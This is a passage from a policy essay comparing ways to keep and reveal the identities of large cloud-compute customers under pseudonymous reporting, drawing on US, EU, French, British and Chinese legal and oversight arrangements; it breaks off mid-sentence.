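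Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American departments, are meant to cover that case. They report to Congress as well as to the department's head, and one of them could read the log of look-ups without the registry office's permission. But an inspector finds misuse only after a name has been revealed, and the president can remove inspectors, as President Trump did with about 17 of them in January 2025.

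Penalties for disclosure, like those in the FinCEN law, should deter an employee from selling a name. They have no effect on disclosures that the government has approved, such as the sharing of tax records with immigration authorities. An official who passes on customer 217's name under a new agreement between departments is following instructions and has no reason to fear prosecution.

Two further rules would make self-authorisation easier to check. One would require the agency to tell each customer about an unmasking after a fixed period, such as six months, unless a judge agreed to extend the secrecy. The other would require it to publish how many requests the registry office received and refused, as ICANN does for domain names. If the office approved every request for several years, the legislature would have reason to doubt that it was reviewing them properly. A few refusals would be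 weaker evidence of proper review, since analysts might file some requests that they expected the office to refuse.

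## A court decides

Courts usually decide whether someone must disclose information, and seldom store it themselves. A judge who orders a bank to identify an account holder doesn't keep the bank's customer list. If a court had to approve each unmasking, it would normally only authorise the disclosure, and the cloud providers or the agency would keep the identity records.

### Why a judge

A judge has less reason than an agency official to approve a doubtful request, because she doesn't run the investigation and nobody measures her work by what it finds. In the United States, federal judges also keep their posts for life unless Congress removes them, so a president who wants a customer identified can replace the head of an agency but not a judge who has refused the request.

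The agency has to give the court its reasons in writing before it learns the customer's name, so it can't come up with a justification afterwards. The judge then has to explain her decision, and an appeal court can correct it. If the agency has read its powers too broadly, one appeal can settle the question for every later request.

Pseudonyms also make it easier to publish such decisions. The judge doesn't need to know the customer's name, and her opinion can discuss the grounds for suspecting "customer 217" without identifying the company. The court could leave out exact figures for the few customers large enough to be recognised from their computing use alone.

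### Who has to sign in the United States

American agencies can often get a cloud customer's name without a judge's approval. *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, a section of the Stored Communications Act of 1986, requires cloud and communications companies to hand over basic customer records in response to a subpoena, which is a legally binding written demand. These records are the customer's name, address, type and length of service, network address and means of payment. Prosecutors can issue a subpoena through a grand jury, and an agency can issue its own if a statute gives it that power, as export-control law does for BIS. The agency doesn't have to tell the customer.

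A judge gets involved only if the provider refuses and the agency asks a court to enforce the subpoena. Even then, the court mostly checks that the demand is within the agency's powers, reasonably specific and relevant to its inquiry. Providers have little reason to refuse, because the U.S. Code protects them from lawsuits when they comply.

The Act is stricter about most other customer records. To get those, the government generally needs the customer's consent, a warrant, or a court order based on "specific and articulable facts" that make the records relevant to a criminal investigation. The government would probably need such an order to get detailed logs of customer 217's computing, although a subpoena is enough for session times and the type of service.

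Under pseudonymous reporting, the regulator would instead receive usage figures routinely and need special permission to learn the customer's name. Congress would have to write a new rule if it wanted a judge to approve each unmasking. It would also have to stop agencies from getting the same name by sending the provider an ordinary subpoena, or the new rule would protect very little.

### Who has to sign in the European Union

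European investigators who want a name from a provider in another country need a signature from a judge or a prosecutor. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), usually called the e-Evidence Regulation, lets authorities in one member state order a provider in another to produce data for a criminal case. It has applied since 18 August 2026, according to the compliance firm Prighter. The text adopted by the Parliament and the Council of the European Union has different rules for two kinds of data that matter here:

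- Subscriber data includes the customer's identity, address and payment details, and the type and duration of the service. A judge, a court, an investigating judge or a public prosecutor can sign the order. If another investigating authority such as the police draws it up, one of these four must validate it.
- Traffic data covers technical records of how somebody used the service, such as times, durations and sizes. Here a prosecutor's signature isn't enough, and a judge, court or investigating judge must sign or validate the order.

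Customer 217's name is subscriber data, while the logs of its computing jobs would probably count as traffic data. Like American law, European law therefore protects the name less than the usage records. When investigators want traffic data, they must usually notify the country where the provider has its office or representative, and that country can object on limited grounds. That country does not review demands for a name. Prosecutors are also a weaker check than judges, because they want the investigation to succeed and in some member states a justice minister can instruct them.

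The provider has 10 days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. In an emergency, an investigating authority that can't get approval in time may demand subscriber data first, if its national law allows this in similar domestic cases. It must seek approval within 48 hours. If the judge or prosecutor refuses, the authority must withdraw the order and delete the data or restrict their use.

A compute regulator could rarely use these orders. According to the EU regulation's preamble, an order must concern a specific offence that has already taken place, and renting ten times as much computing as before isn't an offence. The regulation leaves administrative investigations to other laws. A company that rents out bare chips might also argue that the regulation doesn't cover it, since a data-processing service is covered only if storage is a defining part of it. A European compute-reporting law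 would need its own unmasking procedure, though it could copy this regulation's rules on signatures and deadlines.

### A French dispute over names and downloads

The closest European judgment concerns online piracy. In France, organisations of copyright holders collect the IP addresses of people who share films or music illegally. A public agency, first called Hadopi and now part of the media regulator Arcom, has internet providers match those addresses to names. It warns a person after the first and second offence. At the third, it refers the case to the public prosecutor, according to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

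Four associations challenged the scheme. According to the legal journal eucrim, the French court thought the agency needed so many names that requiring independent approval in advance would be nearly impossible in practice. The court asked the EU's highest court what European law demanded.

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), case C-470/21, the judges allowed an agency to obtain the names behind IP addresses without a court's approval in each case. National law must meet four conditions:

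1. Internet providers must store names, IP addresses and traffic data separately, so that nobody can combine them while they are in storage.
2. The agency may use its access only to identify suspects. Its officials may not track what people do online, or tell anyone except the prosecutor which files they looked at.
3. If the same person keeps offending, a court or an independent administrative body must give its approval before officials link the name to the titles of the works involved. The review can't be entirely automated.
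4. An independent outside body must regularly check that the system works and that nobody can abuse it.

The third condition requires officials to get approval once a further link could allow precise conclusions about somebody's private life. A court or another independent body can give that approval. Software may presumably sort the requests, but a person has to take part in the decision.

The claimants were disappointed. La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024), from the digital-rights group that gave the case its name, complains that the court authorised mass, automated access for petty purposes without prior review by a court. The complaint is fair for the first two warnings, but the third condition still requires review for persistent offenders. EDRi's *Hadopi law (2009–2026)* (2026), from a European network of digital-rights groups, accepts that the claimants lost on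 the principle but points to the many conditions the judges attached.

On 30 April 2026, exactly two years later, the French court found that the scheme did not meet those conditions and was contrary to EU law. The Conseil d'État's *Protection des droits d'auteur contre le piratage* (2026) gives two reasons: French rules didn't make internet providers store the data separately, and they let Arcom match names to works more than twice without a judge's prior authorisation. The court ordered the government to correct this. La Quadrature du Net's *Hadopi (2009–2026)* (2026) describes the result as an order to repeal the core provisions of the decree behind the scheme.

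Arcom kept part of its power. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Arcom may still match names to works in order to send a first or second warning. For serious counterfeiting offences, it may also ask who a user is without checking how the internet provider stored the data.

Customers who rent thousands of chips are mostly companies, so a judgment about individuals' private lives probably doesn't bind a compute regulator directly, but its reasoning is still useful. The judges let the agency learn a name when little else came with it, and wanted outside approval before officials linked the name to a more revealing record. Unmasking customer 217 links a name to months of dates, chip counts and operations in one step, which is more like the third offence than the first.

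France's concern about volume hardly applies to compute reports. If the regulator asked for all 300 names in one year, the judges would decide slightly more than one request per working day.

### What the US Constitution leaves open

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and often requires the government to get a warrant from a judge. Lu, writing in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, asks which compute data the amendment protects. Much depends on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* recounts. In 1979, the court applied it to the telephone numbers a customer dials, because the telephone company records them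 for its own business.

Lu reasons by analogy that the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect customers' identity and payment details, the amount of computing they buy, the usage logs or the details of the hardware. The government could therefore probably require providers to report all of these without a warrant.

Lu thinks the Fourth Amendment probably protects encrypted training data and models. A customer who encrypts files has taken deliberate steps to hide them, like someone who locks a briefcase. The law professor Orin Kerr has argued that encryption is closer to translating a text into another language, which has never given a text constitutional protection. Lu cites the reply that a reader can learn a language or work out a simple code, but can't work out a modern encryption key from general knowledge. She also cites recent mobile phone rulings in which the Supreme Court treated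 large collections of digital data differently from physical objects.

If a provider searches customers' data mainly to help the government, a court may treat it as a government agent and apply the Fourth Amendment to the search. This is unlikely if the provider only reports what it already records for billing.

Lu makes a similar distinction under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts would probably uphold a duty to report names, payment details and hours of computing, because these are plain facts. They might apply a stricter test if a provider had to judge whether a customer's model could be used maliciously.

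The best argument for stronger protection of names comes from *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court required a warrant for a long record of a phone's locations even though the phone company held it. A long record of a company's computing, with the name attached, also reveals far more than a single purchase. But the court stressed that people can hardly live without a phone and that phones record their locations automatically. A company that rents ten thousand chips, by contrast, has made a deliberate purchase. Courts therefore seem more likely to adopt Lu's view, in which case unmasking a customer would need a judge's approval only if Congress required it.

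### Hearings without the customer

A regulator may worry that customer 217 will delete its records or move its work abroad if it learns of the investigation. The regulator will then ask the judge to decide without telling the customer, and nobody at the hearing will argue for the customer.

The judge also depends on the regulator to describe the evidence accurately. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of a book by Kerr, recounts how a Louisiana detective applied for an arrest warrant without mentioning that facial-recognition technology had produced the suspect's name. He wrote instead that "a credible source" had identified the man. A judge signed the warrant, and police in Georgia later jailed the wrong man for six days.

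In customer 217's case, a tenfold rise in computing could come from a secret training run or from a chatbot that suddenly became popular. The total number of operations isn't enough to tell which. The judge would need to know how much data the machines exchanged and whether they worked as one cluster, and would probably need help interpreting that information. The law could require the regulator to list the innocent explanations it considered, with the evidence against each.

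The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists, offers a partial remedy. Since 2015 it has been able to appoint security-cleared outsiders to argue against the government or explain technical matters. A court that handled compute cases could do the same.

When secrecy isn't essential, a customer can defend itself under its pseudonym. The court would send a notice through the provider, and a lawyer would appear for "customer 217". American courts already do something similar when a company sues an anonymous internet user. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court held that the company must try to notify the user and produce evidence for its claim before a judge orders anyone to reveal the name.

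### Courts that rarely refuse

Critics often point out that secret courts rarely say no. From 1979 to 2012, the surveillance court rejected 11 of about 34,000 applications. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate in 2013 that these figures left out requests the government had withdrawn or rewritten after the court raised objections. Over three months of that year, the court's questions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the applications.

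The federal courts have since published fuller statistics. In 2018 the surveillance court received 1,318 applications. It granted 985 as submitted, modified 261, denied 42 in part, and denied 30 entirely. It rejected only 2.3% outright but changed or rejected about a quarter. The proportions may be different now, but they show how misleading an approval rate alone can be.

A judge who asks many questions can still miss what an agency leaves out. The surveillance court approved four successive applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in them. The inspector general could compare the applications with the FBI's own files, which the judges normally don't see. A compute regulator would likewise need an auditor to compare a sample of its applications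 with the evidence behind them.

### Foreign customers

Foreign customers, whom the American proposals mainly target, have fewer ways to object. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A foreign developer with no other ties to the United States might therefore have no constitutional claim, even if courts began to protect the names of American customers.

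A provider can sometimes object to a demand because complying would break another country's law. The U.S. Code gives it 14 days to do so, but only if the demand is for the contents of communications and that country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. For a demand for a customer's name, the provider would have to rely on the courts' general practice of taking foreign law into account, which is harder to predict.

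The European rules are somewhat better for foreigners. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the authority must tell the person whose data it obtains, although it can delay if telling them would endanger the investigation. That person can challenge the order, but only in the courts of the country that issued it. A Japanese company could therefore have to hire lawyers in a member state where it has never done business.

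### The request for customer 217

Suppose the identity record is with the provider and the law requires a judge's order. An ordinary request might take this course, with invented times for the court and the provider's 10 days borrowed from the e-Evidence Regulation:

1. On days 1 to 3, the regulator's lawyers write an application with the code, the computing figures and the reason for wanting the name.
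2. On days 4 to 8, a judge reads it, consults a technical adviser and asks for more evidence.
3. On day 9, she signs an order for this one code. It lists the officials who may see the name and sets a date for telling the customer.
4. By day 19, the provider looks up the name and sends it to the regulator.

The regulator would have 11 of its 30 days left. If the agency's own registry office had the record, staff could decrypt it on day 9, which would leave 21. The judge would sign on day 23 if she first gave customer 217's lawyer two weeks to reply. A provider that used its full 10 days would then answer on day 33, after the training run had ended. A hearing with both sides would fit within the 30 days only if the provider had to answer much faster. A one-day deadline would be reasonable, since the look-up takes minutes.

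In an emergency, the judge's approval could come afterwards. If someone were using customer 217's machines to attack hospitals, the regulator could demand the name at once, get it within eight hours and go to the judge within 48. The emergency exception in the U.S. Code also lets a provider volunteer a customer's records when somebody is in danger of death or serious physical injury.

If a judge rejects the demand after the regulator has already learned the customer's name in an emergency, the regulator can delete the name from its files, but its officials will remember it. The definition of an emergency therefore has to be narrow. The European definition requires an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or to critical infrastructure whose failure would cause such a threat. An unexplained training run wouldn't meet it without further evidence.

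Requiring a court order doesn't change how many names one theft exposes, which is still 50 or 300 depending on who holds the records. The court also can't see look-ups that nobody asked it to approve, so an auditor still has to compare the custodian's log with the court orders.

### A court that holds the key

A court could prevent such look-ups if it held the decryption key. The agency would keep the encrypted central file. After a judge signed an order, a court clerk would decrypt customer 217's entry and send the name to the regulator. The key would protect only the central copy, because the providers would still have readable lists for billing.

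Courts are not well equipped to hold the key. They would need secure hardware, a spare key, and technicians who could answer an urgent request at night. Their computer systems aren't necessarily safer than an agency's, as the theft of sealed files from the US federal courts showed.

The court would also hold the key as well as authorise its use. A judge has much less reason than an investigating agency to misuse that power, but a clerk with access to the key could sell names, and a government that controlled the court could have any entry opened. Giving the court only a share of the key, with the rest held elsewhere, would reduce both risks.

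## An independent custodian holds the names

A cloud provider may have invested in customer 217 or compete with it, and a regulator wants the name for its own investigation. An independent custodian would store the identity records but neither sell computing nor enforce the rules on it. It would gain little from learning who customer 217 is, so it could refuse a weak request from the regulator without harming an investigation of its own. It could also answer a well-founded request without telling the provider, so the provider couldn't warn a partner or stall.

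An independent custodian could issue one code per customer across all providers, as an agency's registry office could. It could also answer some questions without unmasking anybody. The regulator might ask whether customer 217 is on an export blacklist, or has the same owner as customer 88, and get a yes or no. The custodian could also forward the regulator's letter asking a customer to explain its tenfold growth. A company whose chatbot had suddenly become popular could reply with evidence under its code.

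An independent custodian works only if the government cannot overrule it. Its independence depends largely on who appoints and dismisses its head, who pays for it, and which courts can order it to hand over records. It also matters whether the custodian stores the records, authorises requests or does both.

### An office that only authorises

British police forces and other public bodies often request communications data, which show who contacted whom, when and where, but not what they said. Most of these requests need approval from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), a watchdog led by a senior judge, Sir Brian Leveson. A separate body, the Office for Communications Data Authorisations, did this work from 2019 until it merged with IPCO in March 2024. IPCO authorises access to the data but is not their custodian, because the telephone and internet companies keep them.

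The office received 329,098 applications in 2024, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Its staff made 320,539 decisions. They authorised 90.9%, returned 9.1% to the applicant for more work and rejected 65 applications, or about one in 5,000. For 2025, EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026) gives 349,097 applications and 316,961 authorisations. Authorisations equalled 91% of applications received that year, compared with 89% in 2024.

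Returned applications can't proceed until the applicant fixes them, so the low number of rejections doesn't necessarily mean that the office approves requests without scrutiny. Staff recorded 46,185 reasons for returning applications in 2024, often several for one application. The most common, at 18%, was that the applicant hadn't shown why it needed the data. Another 12% concerned proportionality, or whether the need justified the intrusion. Most of the rest were more technical, such as wrong dates or boxes ticked by mistake. The office therefore does a good deal of quality control as well as the weighing of reasons that would protect customer 217.

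IPCO aims to decide urgent applications within six working hours, the next category by the end of the following working day, and routine ones by the end of the sixth working day. Applicants choose the category, and by April 2024 they were marking 25% of applications as urgent, more than twice the share in 2019, which slowed the routine ones. Inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the label, much as Tucows had found with its "urgent" requests. IPCO reduced the share to 18% by November.

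A compute custodian would have far less to do. If the regulator asked for all 300 names in one year, those requests would equal about two hours of the British office's work. The custodian could study each request for days, though a permanent staff would be hard to justify for so few cases. A government could give the job to an existing watchdog instead.

The British model has a large gap, because intelligence agencies' requests on national security grounds and the most urgent police requests bypass the office. A compute regulator would probably invoke national security often, so the same exception could cover many of the requests that most need an outside check.

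### How far the British office can resist the government

IPCO has challenged powerful institutions. In 2021 it found errors at the UK National Authority for Counter-Eavesdropping, which was approving its own requests for communications data. According to IPCO's *Report published on oversight and use of investigatory powers*, the commissioner withdrew that power and restored it only after an inspection in December 2022. In October 2026 IPCO publicly criticised GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, for losing track of thousands of memory sticks and other storage devices, as Martin (2026) reported in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*.

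Ministers have resisted IPCO too. In July 2024 the Foreign Secretary refused to show the commissioner documents that officials had cited in applications, arguing that they fell outside the commissioner's remit. No public authority had refused him a document before. The commissioner formally requested them under his legal power to compel disclosure, and a new Foreign Secretary released them that September. A compute custodian would need a similar power, because it can't judge a request properly if the regulator decides which evidence it sees.

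The watchdog fared worse in a dispute with GCHQ and MI5, the domestic security service, which had both asked companies to hand over data voluntarily. Under a code of practice, public authorities were not supposed to ask telecoms operators to use exemptions in data protection law to disclose communications data. The commissioner concluded that both agencies had wrongly disregarded the code, although he accepted that following it strictly would be unworkable. The government then left the rule out of the new code, which took effect in June 2025. A regulator that couldn't persuade a compute custodian to release a customer's name might likewise ask the cloud provider to hand it over voluntarily. The law would have to forbid this, preferably in a statute, which is harder to change than a code of practice.

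The government can also pressure the office through its budget. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, funds IPCO and legally employs its staff. For 2025/26 it allocated £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, although applications had risen by 45% since 2020. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections and slower decisions. Slow decisions would give the police a reason to ask to bypass the office.

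A government can also leave a watchdog without a permanent head. Britain's Biometrics Commissioner decides whether the police may keep the DNA and fingerprints of certain people they haven't convicted. The government had planned to abolish the post and move its casework to IPCO, but its bill had not passed when Parliament dissolved in May 2024. The commissioner who reported on the year to March 2025 was an interim appointee, serving while the government looked for a permanent one. A law could guard against both problems by funding a compute custodian through a fixed fee on large customers and having a deputy take over automatically whenever the top post is empty.

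### Overseers inside the US Treasury

Another arrangement leaves the records with the government but has outsiders oversee how it searches them. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began collecting payment messages from SWIFT, a Belgian company that passes instructions between banks, to trace terrorists' money. A 2010 agreement between the United States and the European Union governs the data from Europe. According to the European Commission, an analyst needs prior evidence of a person's link to terrorism before searching for them. Independent overseers monitor the searches and can question or block any that are too broad. The agreement lets the Commission appoint one of the overseers, subject to American consent and a security clearance.

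For compute reports, this would put an overseer in the agency's registry office with the power to stop the decryption of customer 217's entry. It would add little delay and no new database. But the overseer would depend on the agency for a desk, a login and probably a clearance, and the agency could perhaps get rid of a stubborn overseer just by withdrawing one of these.

Someone else therefore has to check that the overseers can do their work. European and American officials periodically review the Treasury programme together. In the review that the European Commission (2012) published, they spoke to the overseers and to a full-time auditor employed by SWIFT, but did not check any log files. For another review, the Commission sent the Treasury its random sample of searches before the visit, which gave the Treasury time to prepare its explanations. According to a European Parliament summary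 of one review, the Commission was satisfied with how the safeguards worked. That is somewhat reassuring, but the Commission had negotiated the agreement and had reasons to want it to succeed. An auditor of compute unmaskings should choose the sample on the spot and compare it with the original logs.

### Escrow for domain names

ICANN uses private companies only for storage. Its standard contract requires domain registrars to regularly deposit copies of their customers' registration data, usually with an escrow agent. The agent may check that a deposit is complete and in the right format, but may not use the data for anything else. If the registrar's contract ends or expires without renewal, the agent releases the deposits to ICANN. ICANN can then transfer the customers to another registrar so that they don't lose their domains when their registrar fails.

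ICANN's escrow agent releases a whole file after one event that everybody can verify, so it never has to judge whether somebody has a good reason to see a name. To unmask one cloud customer, a compute escrow agent would release a single entry because of a suspicion, and it would need a court or an authorising office to make that decision. The ICANN model would work better for preserving customer records in case a cloud provider goes bankrupt, since investigators might need to know years later who had trained a particular model.

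### When the president dismisses the watchdog

The US Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the attacks of 2001 to review the government's counterterrorism work. On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump took office, a White House official emailed two of its members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. When they did not, the president dismissed them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). He also removed a third Democrat, whose term had only days left. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that he did not accuse any of them of wrongdoing. Just Security reports that this left the five-seat board with one active member, too few for a quorum.

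LeBlanc and Felten sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had earlier presided over the surveillance court, ruled that their dismissal was unlawful and ordered the government to reinstate them. The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended his order that July. Bloomberg Law explains that the judges thought a law must explicitly limit the president's power of removal, and the law that created the board doesn't. Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (2025) record in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* that the court then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a similar case, *Trump v. Slaughter*.

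Rebecca Slaughter had been a member of the Federal Trade Commission, whose statute let the president dismiss her only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this limit was unconstitutional. It overruled a 1935 decision that Congress had relied on when it set up dozens of independent commissions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that, because the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. An agency exercises executive power when it applies a law to private parties, for example by issuing binding rules, deciding cases or suing. Explicit statutory protection, which the privacy board lacked, would therefore no longer stop a president from dismissing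 the head of an ordinary regulator.

On the same day, the court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new custodian would have no such history, but it could argue that it has no executive power. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates has such power, though Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve.

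The argument for protection from dismissal would be strongest for a body that only stored identity records. It would not issue rules or bring lawsuits, and the regulator could enforce the providers' duty to deposit the records. If the body also approved and refused requests, its work would look more like deciding cases. An American custodian therefore seems somewhat safer from dismissal if it leaves authorisation to the courts, but no court has ruled on such a body.

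Congress could also make a dismissal less useful to the president by setting quorum rules and requiring supermajority votes, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. Suppose a custodian had five members and needed four votes to unmask a customer. If the president dismissed two members who opposed a request, the remaining three could not approve it, and the Senate would have to confirm any replacements. The loss of members that kept the privacy board from overseeing the government properly would keep this custodian from unmasking anyone. That would protect customer 217 from a hostile president, but it would also block honest requests while the seats stayed empty.

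British law protects the head of IPCO better. The Prime Minister appoints him for three years and can dismiss him early only if both Houses of Parliament agree, or in a few cases such as a prison sentence. The Prime Minister can still decline to reappoint him.

### A public body, a company or an international organisation

A president can't dismiss the managers of a private escrow firm, because its owners choose them. But an agency with subpoena power could demand a name from the firm as easily as from a cloud provider, unless the law ruled that out. The firm would also want to keep the contract, so it would have a reason to please whoever awarded it. Ownership can change as well. Iron Mountain, which ICANN appointed as an escrow agent in 2007, sold its escrow business to the British company NCC Group in 2021. A compute contract would need a clause that let the government block a sale to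 a cloud provider or an AI developer. (The word "escrow" doesn't guarantee a private custodian, since the US government chose two of its own departments as escrow agents for its Clipper encryption chip in the 1990s.)

An international organisation would have the best protection from courts, because treaties usually make such an organisation's archives inviolable. A Japanese developer that rented chips in the United States might trust it more than any American body. But its member states could force out its head. In 2002 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani, after a campaign by the United States. A tribunal found the dismissal unlawful the following year, but he did not return. States would also have to negotiate a treaty first, and few would want to store the names of their defence contractors abroad.

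A public body is probably the best of these choices for reports to a national regulator, if the law protects its head and its budget. If the president can dismiss its head at will, it loses much of its advantage over the agency's own registry office. An international organisation makes more sense if several governments share the compute reports and none trusts another to keep the names.

### The request for customer 217

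Suppose a public body stores all 300 identity records and also authorises requests, in two separate units, and that it works to the British target times. A routine request could go like this:

1. The regulator sends customer 217's code, the computing figures, its reason for wanting the name and the innocent explanations it has considered.
2. A case officer in the authorising unit checks whether a yes-or-no answer or a forwarded letter would be enough. She may return the request for more evidence.
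3. If she approves it, she signs an order for that one code. This happens by the end of the sixth working day, or about eight days after the request.
4. A records officer in the other unit decrypts the entry and sends the name and declared owners to the officials listed in the order. The system copies the look-up to an outside auditor.
5. The custodian tells customer 217 after a fixed period, unless a judge extends the secrecy.

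After one full review, the regulator would have 22 of its 30 days left. If the case officer returned the request once and the regulator took two days to improve it, 12 days would be left after a second full review. In an urgent case, the regulator could get the name the same day.

The regulator can't learn the name unless the custodian agrees, and the provider doesn't find out that anybody asked. One theft from the custodian exposes all 300 names. The auditor should notice if the records officer opens an entry without an order. Misuse by the head of the custodian is harder to detect, because she supervises both units and could have one approve what the other carries out. Putting the authorising unit in a different institution would solve this but add some delay.

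### One more list to steal

The main objection to an independent custodian is that it creates another copy of the names, as a list inside the agency would. If the custodian has the same 5% chance of a break-in each year, the average loss again rises from 15 names a year to about 29. A small new body might also have weaker security than a large agency, although GCHQ's missing storage devices show that size and expertise don't guarantee good security.

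The custodian can reduce this risk because it has so little to store. Three hundred records would fit in a small file on a computer with no network connection, in a locked room. Staff could bring in new entries by hand and carry out one name at a time. If this lowered the custodian's chance of a break-in from 5% to 1%, the average loss would be 300 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.99), or about 18 names a year, which is about three more than if the providers alone had the names.

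A body that only authorised requests, as the British office does, would not create another list of names. Providers would keep the names, and nobody could unmask customer 217 until the body had approved the request. But the provider would then have to look up the name, so it would again learn which of its customers the regulator was investigating.

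## Two institutions each hold half of the record

A custodian's list is worth stealing because every entry links a code to a name. Lawmakers could make the list less valuable by dividing each entry between two institutions. One would know which reference number belongs to customer 217, and the other would know which company has that reference number:

customer 217 → reference number → company name

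Only someone who obtained both institutions' answers would learn the customer's name. Organisational separation and law keep the two halves of the record apart. Each institution can read its own file at any time, and no encryption would stop the two from identifying every customer if they exchanged files.

### China's identity system for AI agents

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of such a split. It describes a Chinese system that its authors helped to build for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for people, such as placing orders or moving money. Online shops and platforms could check that a verified person is responsible for an agent, but only a legal authority could find out who.

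The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, holds one half of the record. The State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency, holds the other. A person registers an agent in four steps:

1. She opens SIC's application, which sends her to the ministry's identity service. The ministry checks who she is, partly with a face scan.
2. The ministry sends SIC a reference number and confirms that it belongs to a real person, but doesn't send her name. She always has the same number at SIC and a different one at any other service.
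3. She registers the agent with SIC, which issues a digital certificate linking it to a verified person. She can add more agents later without another face scan.
4. When the agent uses a service that demands accountability, it presents proof of the certificate, and the service keeps that proof.

The ministry can now turn the reference number into a person, and SIC can turn it into a list of agents. Suppose the agent cheats a shop and the shop complains. The trace would go like this:

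1. The shop hands over the proof it kept, which identifies the agent.
2. A legal authority orders SIC to disclose the agent's reference number. SIC does so and has no further part in the case.
3. The authority orders the ministry to say whose number it is.
4. The authority combines the two answers and learns whose agent cheated the shop.

For agents that belong to companies, a government body that manages company registration data takes the ministry's place. Because companies' identities are largely public, He and colleagues describe only the procedure for individuals in detail. That reasoning doesn't apply to compute reports, since a company's name may be public while its link to a large training run is secret.

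To match agents to names, a thief would have to steal both SIC's register of agents and the ministry's record of names. A single register would expose both at once. But all of one person's agents share one reference number, so SIC can see which agents belong together. Once an authority has traced one of them, it knows whose number it is and could identify the person's other agents by asking only SIC. An authority could also start from a name, get the number from the ministry, and then get the list of agents from SIC. According to He and colleagues, a separate number for each agent would stop SIC from linking them, but would make it harder to block or trace all of a person's agents at once.

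### Did the system open?

The July 2026 paper said the system was built and would open to the public in the third quarter. Nobody appears to have announced a launch since.

Similar Chinese projects did go ahead and are easy to mistake for this system. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*, report that agents received more than 2,000 identity codes at a conference in Beijing, under a new set of national standards. Xinhua's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) covers another network, which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, began testing in Xiamen on 18 September after an earlier trial in Beijing. Neither report mentions dividing records between the ministry and SIC.

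New rules may give the split system a firmer legal basis. Biometric Update's *China moving to distributed digital ID on blockchain as of March 2027* reports that 11 Chinese government bodies issued rules on 13 November for digital identities that users control, and that the rules encourage using these identities for AI agents. According to IThome's *国家网信办等十一部门联合公布《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》，2027 年 3 月 1 日起施行* (2026), the public security authorities will check individuals through channels that include the same national identity service. The builders may be waiting for the rules to take effect or have opened the system without publicity.

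### What the split does not prevent

He and his colleagues concede that no technical control blocks an improper request. The system relies on staff at both agencies to demand a valid legal document. Neither agency tells the person being traced. Only the legal authority could, because only it sees both agencies' answers. A state that commands both agencies can identify anyone, and the paper acknowledges that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both.

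The Ministry of Public Security's double role makes tracing someone easier than the paper suggests. Law-enforcement authorities as well as courts may carry out traces, and the ministry runs the police. A police investigator who had the reference number from SIC could get the name from a colleague in the ministry, so only one outside agency would have to cooperate. A compute-reporting law would have the same flaw if it gave one half of the record to the regulator.

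A trace can also lead to the wrong person. Someone could pay a stranger to pass the face scan once, then register any number of agents in that stranger's name, much as a cloud customer could sign up through a shell company.

The paper's authors have a stake in the system. Yifan He, the lead author, is the founder and chief executive of Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that runs it for SIC. Red Date had promoted an earlier identity system in its *Introduction of China RealDID System* (2024). The other authors work at SIC, at the registry that issues the agents' addresses and at the company-data body. None of them lists the Ministry of Public Security as an employer, so the paper describes the ministry's half of the record from outside.

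The paper discloses these ties. Its concessions deserve more trust than its claims about how well the separation works, because the concessions run against the authors' interests and outsiders can't inspect the system to check the claims. The authors say they intend to publish how often authorities use the trace, but only if the government clears the figure.

### Two logs and no complete audit

SIC can record which agent's number it disclosed, when, and on whose authority. The ministry can record which number it looked up. According to He and colleagues, nobody can currently combine the two logs into a complete record of who was behind which agent, because anyone who could would hold both halves. The division that protects people from a dishonest official therefore also makes it harder to catch a dishonest authority. The paper elsewhere calls the path of compulsion "auditable", but each step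 can be audited only on its own. He and colleagues suggest an oversight body that could demand and compare both logs, though that body might then be able to identify people itself.

An auditor can check a good deal without learning any names, however. Suppose every court order had a case number and contained a random number r. Each institution would log the case number next to a scrambled value:

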